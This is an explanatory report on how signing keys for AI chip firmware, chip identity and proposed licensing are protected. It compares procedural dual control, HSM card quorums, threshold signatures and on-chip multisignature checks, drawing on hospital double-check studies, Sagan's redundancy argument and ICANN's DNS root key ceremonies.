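# Threshold signatures and multi-party computation versus procedural dual control for AI chip signing keys

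## What signing keys control on an AI chip, and four places to require a quorum

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. They depend on firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. A chip with secure boot runs only firmware that carries a valid digital signature from the manufacturer, which makes these signatures with a secret called a signing key. Anyone who can use this key can change what the chips will run, and some governance proposals would add another key that controls whether they run at all.

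One dishonest or coerced person could do a lot of damage with either key, so security engineers require several people to agree before anyone can sign. Procedural dual control enforces this with rules, locks, cameras and audits. Threshold signatures enforce it mathematically by giving each person a piece of the key and letting several of them sign together without ever putting the pieces in one place. This is an application of multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a result without showing one another their secret inputs.

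### Signatures and secure boot

A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, and nobody has a practical way to work out a well-chosen private key from the public one. To sign a file M, the signer runs it through a hash function H, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. The signer then computes a signature σ = Sign(private key, H(M)), and anyone can run Verify(public key, H(M), σ), which returns "accept" or "reject".

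*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, says that a valid signature assures the recipient that code has not changed since it was signed and identifies who controlled it at that time. Strictly, the mathematics shows only that someone able to use the private key signed this exact file. Most of the controls in this field exist because a valid signature does not show whether that person had permission to sign.

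Secure boot checks signatures every time a chip starts. The processor first runs boot code that the manufacturer built permanently into the silicon. This code checks the signature on the next piece of software and starts it only if the signature is valid, and that piece then checks the one after it. The protection depends on the boot code using the right public key. Chips commonly store only a hash of that key, in fuses that the factory can burn once and never reset. The full key comes with the firmware, and the boot code confirms that the key's hash matches the one in the fuses.

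The specification for *Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance's open design for the security core of data-centre chips, sets out the sequence in detail. The boot code hashes the list of vendor keys supplied with the firmware and compares the result with the value stored in the fuses. It checks that the key in use has not been revoked, then verifies signatures from the vendor and the chip's owner. Next, it compares each firmware component with the hash the signers approved. Finally, it checks the firmware's version against a counter in the fuses, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old, properly signed release with a known vulnerability.

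Nvidia says much less about its own chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's boot process from driver code, patents and a forum post by an Nvidia engineer. A small security processor starts first. The host computer then gives it the firmware for the chip's control processor, and the security processor checks Nvidia's signature before letting that firmware run. The paper's threat model allows an attacker to control the whole server and try to overwrite the GPU's firmware, and the signature check is the defense against this.

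### Firmware keys, identity keys and licence keys

All of this depends on the firmware root key, which authorises the chip's lowest-level software. The chip permanently stores the key's public half or a hash of it. This key exists today and is rarely used to sign, perhaps a few times for each release.

Signing keys also authenticate the chips themselves. Each H100 leaves the factory with its own secret identity key burned into its fuses, and Nvidia certifies that key through a chain of certificates ending at the company's root authority. The chip derives a further key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses it to sign reports on its own state. A customer's software can follow the chain to confirm that the GPU is genuine and running the expected firmware. The manufacturer's key is more valuable to a thief than any one chip's secret, because it can certify any number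 of chips, while a chip's secret only allows the thief to impersonate that chip. In the Caliptra design, the manufacturer's key sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs with it without releasing it. The HSM connects directly to the production line and must sign once for every chip made, so having a group of people approve each signature is impractical.

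The licence key is still a proposal. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a module on the chip that blocks operation unless the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing a licence. It adds that similar hardware licences already have some commercial uses, and that AI chips already contain part of the necessary machinery. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design in which circuits on the chip generate random numbers, the authoriser signs them, and each valid signature permits a limited amount of computation. Its illustrative figures are a million chips with a thousand such circuits each, and two licences per circuit per day, which requires two billion signatures daily. Machines would have to do the signing, and people could approve only the policy the machines follow. Related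 proposals, such as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would have several states sign changes to the rules that chips enforce.

US legislation has not gone that far. The Chip Security Act deals with tracking where chips are. It was still under consideration in mid-November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

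### Why a root key is hard to replace

If a key's hash is stored in fuses, a leak can't be fixed simply by issuing a new key, as it can with an ordinary password or certificate. Intel Boot Guard, a secure-boot technology for PCs and servers, has had this problem several times. In Boot Guard, code signed by Intel runs before the firmware and checks a first manifest, which is used to verify a second, which is used to verify the first block of firmware. The computer's fuses hold the hash that anchors the first manifest.

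*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) traces three leaks of Boot Guard private keys. In October 2022, somebody posted six gigabytes of Lenovo-related firmware material on GitHub, including five of the keys. In 2023, a ransomware gang stole 1.5 terabytes from the computer maker MSI and released four more keys, which affected 116 MSI devices. In 2025, two keys turned up in a firmware update package for Clevo machines, partly in unencrypted files, and Matrosov and Pagani found 15 Gigabyte firmware images that relied on them. An attacker with such a key can write malicious firmware that the computer will trust from the moment it starts. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, said in an advisory on the Clevo leak that the attacker would gain persistent and stealthy control of the device. Clevo had reportedly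 withdrawn the package but had announced no public remedy.

Firmware released in 2025 still depended on keys from the earlier leaks. In their slides for a talk of the same title that October, Matrosov and Pagani explained that the hash is in the hardware and nobody can change it.

Newer designs leave some room for recovery. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, requires that secure boot allow the verification key to be revoked or rotated. Caliptra does this with spare keys. Its fused hash covers a list of up to four conventional vendor keys, and burning another fuse revokes one of them. This improves on Boot Guard, but the spares can run out, and someone has to burn the fuse on every affected machine, including those whose owners don't want it done.

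### Theft, misuse and loss

The Boot Guard cases are all thefts, but a signing key can also cause harm without being stolen. Cooper and colleagues list separately the signing of unauthorised or malicious code, which can result from an honest mistake, an insider attack or an intrusion into the systems that build and sign software. Petrie adds the destruction of the key, which matters less for ordinary software. Refusing to use the key has the same effect for as long as the refusal lasts. The consequences of each harm depend on which key is involved.

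| Key | Theft | Misuse in place | Loss or denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware root key | The thief can sign any firmware for as long as chips trust the key | Altered firmware goes out under a genuine signature | Chips keep running what they have, but get no more security fixes |
| Key that certifies identities | Impostor devices pass as genuine chips | The manufacturer's own system certifies a device it should not | New chips ship without certificates; existing certificates stand |
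| Licence key (proposed) | The thief can issue unlimited licences | Somebody licenses a user whom the rules exclude | Chips stop when their allowance runs out |

Misuse is somewhat easier to contain than theft. It ends when the culprit loses access, and a good log records which files the key signed, although existing signatures stay valid until the chips start rejecting them. The consequences of loss vary most from key to key. If a chipmaker loses a firmware key, the problem grows over months as flaws appear that it cannot patch. Losing a licence key could cause trouble within days, since Petrie suggests licences that last about that long. Keeping more copies of a key reduces the risk of loss but increases the risk of theft.

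### The m-of-n quorum

An m-of-n quorum (also written k-of-n or t-of-n) requires any m of n named signers to take part before a key can be used. A signer may be a person, an organisation or a machine. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two dishonest signers cannot use the key by themselves, and signing can continue if two signers are ill or have lost their credentials.

The same rule also lets signers block signing. Any n − m + 1 signers, called a blocking set, can prevent a quorum by staying away. Under 3-of-5, a blocking set has three members. Under 4-of-5, misusing the key takes four conspirators instead of three, but only two signers are needed to halt signing. For a given n, raising m makes misuse harder but obstruction easier, so a key that must never sign wrongly needs a different quorum from one that must never stop signing.

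### One firmware release, four places to count signers

An organisation that requires three of five people to approve each signature must also decide where to enforce that rule. The four options are the room where signing happens, the hardware module that holds the key, the signature scheme itself, and the chip that receives the signature.

Suppose a chipmaker needs to send out a firmware update to fix a flaw in chips already in customers' data centres. In the workflow that Cooper and colleagues describe, developers commit their changes to version control, a build system turns the code into a firmware image, and the team tests the image under development keys that chips in the field should not accept. One or more approvers review the finished code. The signing system confirms the approvals and signs the image with the production key, and the image goes out to machines that hold the matching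 public key. Suppose also that one of the company's five authorised signers wants to send out a different image that contains a back door.

If the company enforces its quorum only through procedures in the signing room, anyone who operates the equipment can sign with the key. The safeguards are a door with two locks, an access list, a camera, and colleagues who are supposed to be watching. An insider might get past them by borrowing a badge or by choosing an evening when the second person signs the log without turning up. Ten minutes alone with the machine would then be enough to produce a valid signature. An audit may reveal the misuse later, provided the insider cannot also edit the log, but by then the signed image may be on its way to customers.

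An HSM can enforce the quorum instead. The company gives each of the five signers a smart card, and the module will not sign until three cards are present. The insider alone in the room would still need two more cards and any PINs that protect them, a flaw in the module, or the help of an administrator who can reset the quorum. The whole key still exists inside the device, so a backup copy protected by a weaker rule would let someone bypass the quorum.

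With a threshold signature, the signers never assemble the whole key. Each signer's computer holds a key share, which reveals nothing about the key on its own, and any three computers can exchange messages to produce one ordinary-looking signature. Splitting a key for storage, as with Shamir's scheme, and reassembling it to sign would put the full key on one machine every time. The insider must steal shares from two other computers or trick them into joining a signing session, and the difficulty depends on how different the computers are. If all five run the same software under the same administrator, that administrator can in effect sign alone. The way the company created the shares also matters, because a machine that generated the whole key and then divided it could have kept a copy.

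Whether the quorum is enforced in the room, in the module or by threshold signing, the chip checks a single signature against a single public key, so it can't tell whether three people agreed or one person cheated. With a multisignature check, the chip holds five public keys and starts the firmware only if three of the matching private keys have each signed it. An insider who controls the chipmaker's entire signing room is then still two signatures short, as long as others really do hold the other keys. The insider would have to obtain two of those keys, corrupt the list of keys before the factory fixes it in the chip, or attack the check itself. The Caliptra specification treats glitching, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage or clock to make it skip a test, as a serious possibility. But glitching generally requires physical access to the machines, so it would be hard to use against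 thousands of customers.

Caliptra's requirement for signatures from both vendor and owner is a check of this sort, in effect 2-of-2, so a rogue employee of the vendor cannot push firmware onto a customer's chips without the customer's key. But the chip checks the owner's key against its fuses only if someone has programmed the hash of that key there. Otherwise it accepts whichever owner key arrives with the firmware, though it reports that key to anyone who later requests an attestation of the chip's state.

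The four controls do not prevent two problems. The first is a chip that trusts the wrong key. Matrosov and Pagani searched 80,000 firmware images for PCs and servers and found that 10% used keys never meant for production, some of them labelled "DO NOT TRUST". A quorum on the production key would not have protected those machines. The second is a developer who puts a back door into the code before the approvers see it. If the review misses it, three honest signers will sign the code, so the developer needs no access to the key and no accomplice among the signers.

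## Procedural dual control: rules, witnesses and how well people keep to them

Procedural dual control relies on a second person who is present, attentive and willing to object. Most of the evidence on how often people really check one another's work comes from hospitals, where nurses have double-checked medicines for decades.

### A signing session from request to audit

Suppose a chipmaker has a firmware update to send out. The release manager files a request with the image's version number, its hash and the names of the people who approved the code. A security officer from outside the release team checks the request against the build records and books a signing session. On the day, a guard checks both signers' identity documents against an access list, and the signing room unlocks only when both have used their badges. Nobody may stay in the room alone, so if one signer needs a break,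 both leave.

A safe with two combination locks holds the signing computer and its password in sealed, numbered bags, and each signer knows one combination. The signers compare the bag numbers with the log from the last session, since a different number would mean somebody had opened a bag in between. One signer then types commands from a printed script, which lists every step and its expected result, while the other ticks off each line. Before the signing command, both compare the hash on the screen with the one in the request. A witness with no stake in the release records any departure from the script, and a camera films the keyboard and screen. Afterwards, everyone signs the log, and the signers put the equipment in new bags and lock it in the safe.

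Months later, an auditor compares the log with the video, the door records and the signatures on the company's released firmware. A signature without a matching session means somebody used the key outside the rules. The custodians of the root key of the internet's domain name system follow much the same procedure in public.

Only the locks physically prevent one person from acting alone, while the other measures deter misuse or expose it later. If one signer tells the other a combination to save a trip to the office, the second signer can open the safe alone.

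### Dual control and split knowledge

Dual control means that two people must act, and split knowledge means that no single person knows the whole secret. Organisations usually want both but can easily end up with only one. If two signers both know every combination to a safe and promise to open it only together, they have no split knowledge, and their dual control depends entirely on the promise because either could open the safe alone. If each signer types half of a password and one then leaves to take a phone call, they have split the knowledge properly but lost dual control, because the other signer is alone with an unlocked machine.

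How the organisation splits the secret also matters. Cutting a six-digit combination in half leaves each holder with only 1,000 possibilities to try instead of a million. A better method is to generate a random string A, as long as the secret K, and compute B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If K is 1011 and A is 0110, then B is 1101. One person keeps A and the other keeps B, and A ⊕ B gives back K. Someone who has only B learns nothing about K except its length, because every possible K corresponds to exactly one A, and all values of A were equally likely.

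Splitting a key between two holders works well for storing it or carrying it between sites. But losing either piece destroys the key, and the holders still have to reassemble it to sign.

### What the written standards require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), last updated in August 2025, is the US government's main catalogue of security measures. Under its control *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, two authorised people must approve an action before it can go ahead, and each organisation decides which actions need this. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people do not always work together, which makes collusion harder. A related control in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* covers changes to important system components. It also requires the two people to have the expertise to judge whether a change correctly implements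 what the organisation approved, and holds them accountable for the change.

Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, have stricter rules because browsers trust their keys automatically. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) allow only staff in designated trusted roles to back up, store or recover an authority's private key, under at least dual control and in a physically secure place. To generate a root key, an authority must use several people and split knowledge, follow a written script, and either film the whole session or have a qualified auditor watch it. Auditors commonly assess authorities against the WebTrust criteria, which also cover control of keys by more than one person. The Forum's rules for code-signing certificates also divide the decision to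 issue a certificate that requires extended identity checks, so that no one person may both validate the application and authorise the certificate.

The US government protects its most sensitive cryptographic keys with a rule called two-person integrity. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the keys. Each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, so a security clearance alone is not enough.

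An auditor can easily confirm that two people entered the room and signed the log, but will find it much harder to establish afterwards whether the second person looked at anything.

### The case for relying on people

The best argument for procedural control is that a person can judge what a request means. A second signer can ask why a release needs signing at eleven at night, why the version number has jumped, or why a colleague seems frightened. Signing software receives only the file or its hash. A competent colleague in the room is also a sensible precaution against insiders, whose authorized access gets them through locked doors. Nuclear security has unusually good records, and Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* reports that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

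Procedural dual control also requires no new cryptography or changes to the chip, so a company can introduce it quickly, even for chips it sold years ago.

When a lock jams, a signer is in hospital or attackers start exploiting a flaw on a Sunday, people can agree on a workaround, write it down and explain it to the auditor later. A threshold scheme that is one share short cannot sign. But an impostor can also invent an emergency, and NIST seems to have become more careful about this. Tenable's *AC 3(2)* preserves an earlier wording under which organisations did not require a second approval when public or environmental safety called for an immediate response. Under the current wording, they are to consider the risk of requiring one in such cases, which leaves the decision open.

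### Double-checking on hospital wards

All of this assumes that the second person really checks. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney, where policy required a second nurse to check most medicines independently, without either nurse telling the other what the answer should be. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then counted the errors by comparing the observers' records with the patients' charts.

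The policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses completed one for more than 93% of them, which is high compliance by the usual measure. But only 36 of the checks, covering 1% of the doses, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse "primed" the other by mentioning a detail the other was meant to verify, such as the name of the drug.

The primed checks made no detectable difference. The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 without a complete double check. These rates are high partly because they include departures from hospital procedure and manufacturers' instructions. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are compatible with either a worthwhile benefit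 or slight harm. The checking took about 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time per dose, which cost roughly A$2.7 million a year across the hospital.

Where a double check was optional, nurses asked for one in 416 of 1,577 cases, and the odds of an error were 29% lower in those cases. Independence can't explain this, since only seven of those checks were independent. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, and the colleague then knows what to look for. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with.

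The Sydney observers saw too few independent checks to tell whether independence helps. A randomised trial published in March 2026 tested this. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through simulated rounds with planted errors, sometimes using single checks and sometimes independent double checks. They caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks.

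This is a real improvement, but smaller than simple probability would suggest. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors independently of the other, both should miss only 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11%. The pairs missed 22%. Part of the gap is probably due to some errors being hard for everyone to see. Another part appears to be social loafing, in which people make less effort when they share a task. Nurses with under five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker of a pair, and double-checking gave them no significant benefit overall. Among experienced nurses, double-checking raised the detection rate from 63.2% to 82.5%.

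Two people can also discuss a step and still miss a mistake in it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check. The double check caught none of them, and in 14 cases the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong. In an earlier simulation, some second nurses reassured or hurried along a colleague who had voiced a concern.

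*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that nurses skipped checks or did them less thoroughly because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a free colleague, or a belief that the risk was low. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse said of a repeated dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Sometimes nobody has settled what the second signature means. In *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, staff at one English hospital trust discovered that the policy's second signature was meant to cover the patient, the drug and the pump settings, while nurses thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe.

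Other studies are inconclusive. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 relevant studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses complied. Across the studies, compliance ranged from 52% to 97%. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, accepted that good studies were scarce but argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but selectively. The 2026 trial somewhat supports that position, at least for experienced staff.

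### How far a ward resembles a signing room

The Sydney hospital gives about 1,800 doses a day. A chipmaker uses its firmware root key far less often, so its signers have less reason to rush and fewer chances to slip into a routine. Their central check is also simpler than a dose calculation, because they only have to see whether two hashes match. But nurses regularly come across real errors, while a signer might go a whole career without seeing a malicious image, which makes it hard to stay alert for one.

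The more serious difference is that the ward studies counted honest mistakes, not thefts. A dishonest signer can wait for a tired partner or prepare misleading paperwork. Still, even an inattentive witness may deter a thief by being there, and hospitals also use two-person checks to stop staff from stealing opioids. The studies are therefore decent evidence on whether a second signer would notice the wrong file, but weak evidence on whether one would prevent a deliberate crime.

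The same priming occurs in signing when one signer reads the hash aloud and the other nods. It is hardly better if both compare the screen with a request form that a dishonest signer filled in. For an independent check, each signer would obtain the hash separately and write it down before entering the room, ideally after building the firmware from the approved source code on a different machine. Separate builds give matching hashes only if the build process produces an identical file every time.

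### Sagan's argument that extra guards can reduce security

The early-career nurses who did worse in pairs fit an older argument about guards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more security staff at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. Engineers add spare components because a system with two independent parts fails only if both do. Sagan gave three reasons why this logic can fail.

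One is common-mode error, in which a single fault disables every component at once. Sagan's example is an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. Suppose each engine fails with probability p, and a fraction c of failures are of this catastrophic kind. With n engines, the aircraft is lost with probability

1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ + ((1 − c)p)ⁿ

The first two terms give the chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and the last gives the chance that all the engines fail separately. With c = 0.4 and an unrealistically high p of 10%, the risk is 10% with one engine and 8.2% with two, but rises to 11.5% with three. Among guards, the equivalent of a catastrophic failure is a recruit who works for the attackers. In a signing room, an extra employee creates the same danger only if they can reach the key alone, which would mean the dual control has a gap.

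Sagan's second reason, social shirking, applies to signing rooms more generally. Unlike spare engines, guards know about each other, and each may relax, believing that somebody else is watching. The remaining reason is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they trust the backup. Sagan cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after a launch in unusually cold weather. Managers at the company that made its booster rockets dropped their objections to the launch when an official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal, but the cold had stiffened both seals.

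On 29 August 2007, three years after Sagan's paper, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, believing the missiles carried no warheads. The aircraft flew to Louisiana the next morning, and nobody noticed the mistake until more than nine hours after it landed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that four groups should have checked the payload before take-off. The base had once marked nuclear missiles with orange cones and several placards, but by then it relied on a single sheet of paper. The same magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* reports that one member of a weapons squadron told investigators that "all the checks were missed, by many different personnel".

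The Air Force investigation blamed a breakdown in training, discipline, supervision and leadership. The failure also looks like shirking, since each group could assume that the other three had done their job, but a badly run base might have missed a single check just as easily. The case does show that four layers of checking can fail together, so multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent can be misleading.

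Sagan's critics mostly accepted that these effects exist and disputed their size. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy had little relevance to the problem and preferred a general assessment of risks. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, went into Sagan's numbers. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried reducing it by a constant proportion instead. If each of n guards has effectiveness e, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which gives these results:

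| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points per added guard | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are the best number and six are useless, while under Bunn's milder assumptions, extra guards help a lot at first and then make little difference. No public data showed which was right. Bunn found it implausible that six guards would be useless, because many facilities employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently think the guards are useful. A larger staff also makes a two-person rule possible, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards used a three-person rule.

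Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's effects. In the model, infiltration by insiders made security decline as the guard force grew, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The decline depended on assuming that the site's capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed as their number rose. This is a useful warning for an organisation that keeps adding signers without adding supervisors, but a simulation can't show how strong these effects are in real teams.

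Bunn suggested measuring them. US nuclear sites already staged mock attacks with harmless weapons, and Bunn wanted to use these exercises to see how the size of a guard force affected its performance. A chipmaker could run a similar test in its signing room by occasionally putting the wrong hash in a script, with a test key in place of the real one, and counting how often the second signer stops the session. Bunn also advised having someone other than the guards design the tests, since guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might be shirking.

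## Hardware modules that require a quorum, and the DNS root key ceremonies

A hardware security module that requires a quorum of cards still protects the key if someone gets past the locks on the signing room. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, has used such modules for the DNS root key since 2010 and publishes almost everything about the process, including video. Its records show what it takes to run a hardware quorum and where the quorum still depends on people following rules.

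### How a module counts signers

In one common design, the module generates an activation secret at random when the company sets up its key, encrypts the key with it, and writes one share of the secret to each of n cards. Any m shares can rebuild the secret, and fewer reveal nothing about it. To sign, the signers insert their cards one after another, and the module rebuilds the secret in its own memory, decrypts the key and signs.

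Entrust, which makes the nShield range of modules, calls such a group of cards an Operator Card Set. According to Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.6 Management Guide* (2026), some of the key data is stored encrypted on an ordinary computer, and only the modules handle unencrypted keys. The cards work only with modules from the same "Security World", Entrust's name for a group of modules, cards and encrypted files. A thief who had enough cards and a copy of the files would therefore still need a module from that Security World. Entrust also advises customers to keep m below n, because one faulty card in a 5-of-5 set would make all five useless.

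Other modules count signed approvals instead of cards. The module stores a public key for each approver. When one of them requests an action, the module issues a token, the others sign it with their private keys, and the module performs the action once it has verified m signatures. This suits modules that companies rent in a cloud provider's data centre, where the signers have no physical access to a card reader. Amazon's CloudHSM can require such approvals for administrative tasks like creating a user. If only those tasks need a quorum, a single application with a valid login can still sign with the module's keys.

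A card quorum also gives little control over what gets signed. The cards unlock the key, and the module then signs whatever the attached computer sends, for as long as the settings allow. nShield customers can make a card set "persistent", so that its keys stay loaded after the signers remove their cards, and can add a time-out. This is convenient for a server that signs all night, but it means three people have in effect approved every file the server submits until morning.

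The quorum can also be a single card. Delinea, whose Secret Server product stores an organisation's passwords, tells customers who protect the product's keys with nShield operator cards to create a 1-of-n set. It also offers a "module only" option that doesn't tie the keys to a card set. Either option may be sensible for software that has to restart without calling three people in, but would be a poor choice for a firmware root key. An auditor who learned only that a company kept its root key in an HSM wouldn't know how many cards, if any, were needed to use it.

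### The administrators' quorum

Somebody also has to set up the modules, replace lost cards and restore keys after a fire. On an nShield, these tasks require a quorum of cards from a separate Administrator Card Set, and the size of the quorum can vary by task.

Suppose a chipmaker requires three of five operator cards to use its firmware root key, but lets any two of four administrators replace an operator card set. Two dishonest administrators could transfer the key to a new set, keep all the cards, and sign. The key is therefore only as safe as the smallest quorum that can gain control of it, which here is two. The chipmaker can disable this recovery when it creates its Security World, but would then lose the use of the key if three of the five operator cards failed. Overlap between the groups also matters, because one employee could hold both an administrator card and an operator card,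 even though no card belongs to both sets.

Entrust sets a minimum of two administrator cards for Security Worlds that follow one security certification, so other customers have to enforce that minimum themselves. According to Entrust's *Managing card sets and softcards*, a user who creates a new operator card set under the strict FIPS 140 Level 3 settings needs to insert only one card from any existing set, once per session. This is fairly harmless, since a new set gives no access to keys that another set protects. Erasing a module commonly requires no quorum either. A guard can then wipe it during a break-in, but so can an angry employee acting alone, and signing at that site stops until the administrators restore the module.

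Thales's Luna modules, which the operators of the internet's root key recently adopted, use one credential to activate keys and a second secret, the Domain Key, to protect them when they are copied to another module or a backup device. Under the 2025 *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* from IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root, any three of seven officers can activate the root key, but rebuilding the Domain Key takes five of seven other people. The higher number makes sense for copies because a thief with a working copy could sign anywhere, away from the cameras. But it also makes recovery easier to block, since losing three shares would prevent it, whereas five officers would have to be absent to prevent ordinary signing. IANA therefore has each shareholder prove every year that they still have their share.

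Some organisations give up their administrative powers. Apple says it destroyed the administrator cards for the modules that protect iCloud Keychain recovery, so that nobody, including Apple, can change the modules' firmware. This removes the two-administrator attack described above, but the modules can never receive a security fix, and the operator has to have enough of them from the start. An nShield customer whose administrator cards become unusable has to build a new Security World and generate new keys. A website could switch to new keys, but a chipmaker whose chips have the old key's hash in their fuses could keep signing only for as long as its existing modules lasted.

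Backups are harder still for some post-quantum signing keys, which the standards forbid anyone to copy out of the hardware.

### Trusting the module's maker

The module's firmware counts the cards, so the chipmaker has to trust the company that wrote it. Modules typically accept updates signed with the module maker's key. Anyone who controls that key could therefore write firmware that skips the count, and find a way to install it. This means the security of the chipmaker's signing key depends on the security of the module maker's key.

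Bugs can have the same effect. In 2019, researchers at Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, showed that an attacker without credentials could take over one manufacturer's module and extract all its keys. By exploiting a mistake in how the module checked firmware signatures, they also installed a back door that survived later updates. Requiring a quorum of cards would not have prevented the attack, because it bypassed the module's authorization checks.

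An attacker has to reach a module to exploit a flaw like this, so isolation is a good defence. The modules that hold the DNS root key stay in a safe most of the time and connect only to a laptop kept in the same safe. Before accepting a new module, IANA's staff compare its serial number and the number on its sealed bag with details the manufacturer has sent separately. This should catch a swap during delivery, but not a flaw that was already in the module when it left the factory.

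### The root key of the internet's name system

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the DNS hierarchy, is a file that lists the servers for .org, .com and every other ending. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures, so that a computer looking up a name can detect a forged answer. Resolvers, the computers that do this checking, come with the public half of one key already installed and trust any answer whose signatures lead back to it.

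The DNS root zone's key signing key (KSK) signs only the list of keys that resolvers should accept. Verisign, which maintains the root zone, signs the zone's everyday records with a second key. That key changes every three months, so the KSK is needed about four times a year. A firmware root key is used about as often, and both keys sit at the top of a chain of trust built into other people's equipment.

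ICANN's affiliate Public Technical Identifiers manages the KSK at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has its own seven Crypto Officers, volunteers from the internet's technical community who don't work for ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. Any three of the seven can activate the key. Seven Recovery Key Share Holders, also volunteers, serve both sites and keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places near their homes. The shares are useless without an encrypted backup of the key, and the backups stay in the safes at the two sites.

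IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access to each site among several roles. The last column shows how many people a signing requires.

| Role | What the person controls | Minimum number |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | Runs the script and holds the guard key, which every deposit box needs along with its owner's key | 1 |
| Internal Witness | Accompanies the administrator into the ceremony room and safe room, and attests to what happened | 2 |
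| First safe controller | The combination of the safe that holds the modules | 1 |
| Second safe controller | The combination of the safe that holds the deposit boxes | 1 |
| Crypto Officer | The key to one deposit box, which contains that officer's credentials for the module | 3 |
| System Administrator | Repairs equipment that fails during the session | 1 |

That makes nine people. No one may serve as both kinds of safe controller, and officers never enter without an escort. The operator needs at least 35 people to fill every role at both sites, including 21 volunteers.

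### A signing ceremony

A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file with the keys it wants signed for the next quarter. The file divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, each with its own bundle of keys. Each signature lasts 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap and a short delay causes no problem.

On the day of the ceremony, the safe controllers open the two safes. The officers and the administrator unlock the deposit boxes, and everyone checks the numbers on the sealed bags. The administrator boots the laptop from read-only media and connects the module. Three officers' credentials go into the module one at a time, and those officers must stay in the room while the module is active.

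The laptop then reads Verisign's file and displays its hash as a number and as a list of 32 unusual words. A Verisign employee, whose identity the staff have checked, reads the words aloud from Verisign's copy while the officers and others follow on the screen. The administrator tells the program to sign only if the words match. This is a better check than most of the checks in the Sydney hospital, because the two versions of the hash come from different organisations and a roomful of people compares them.

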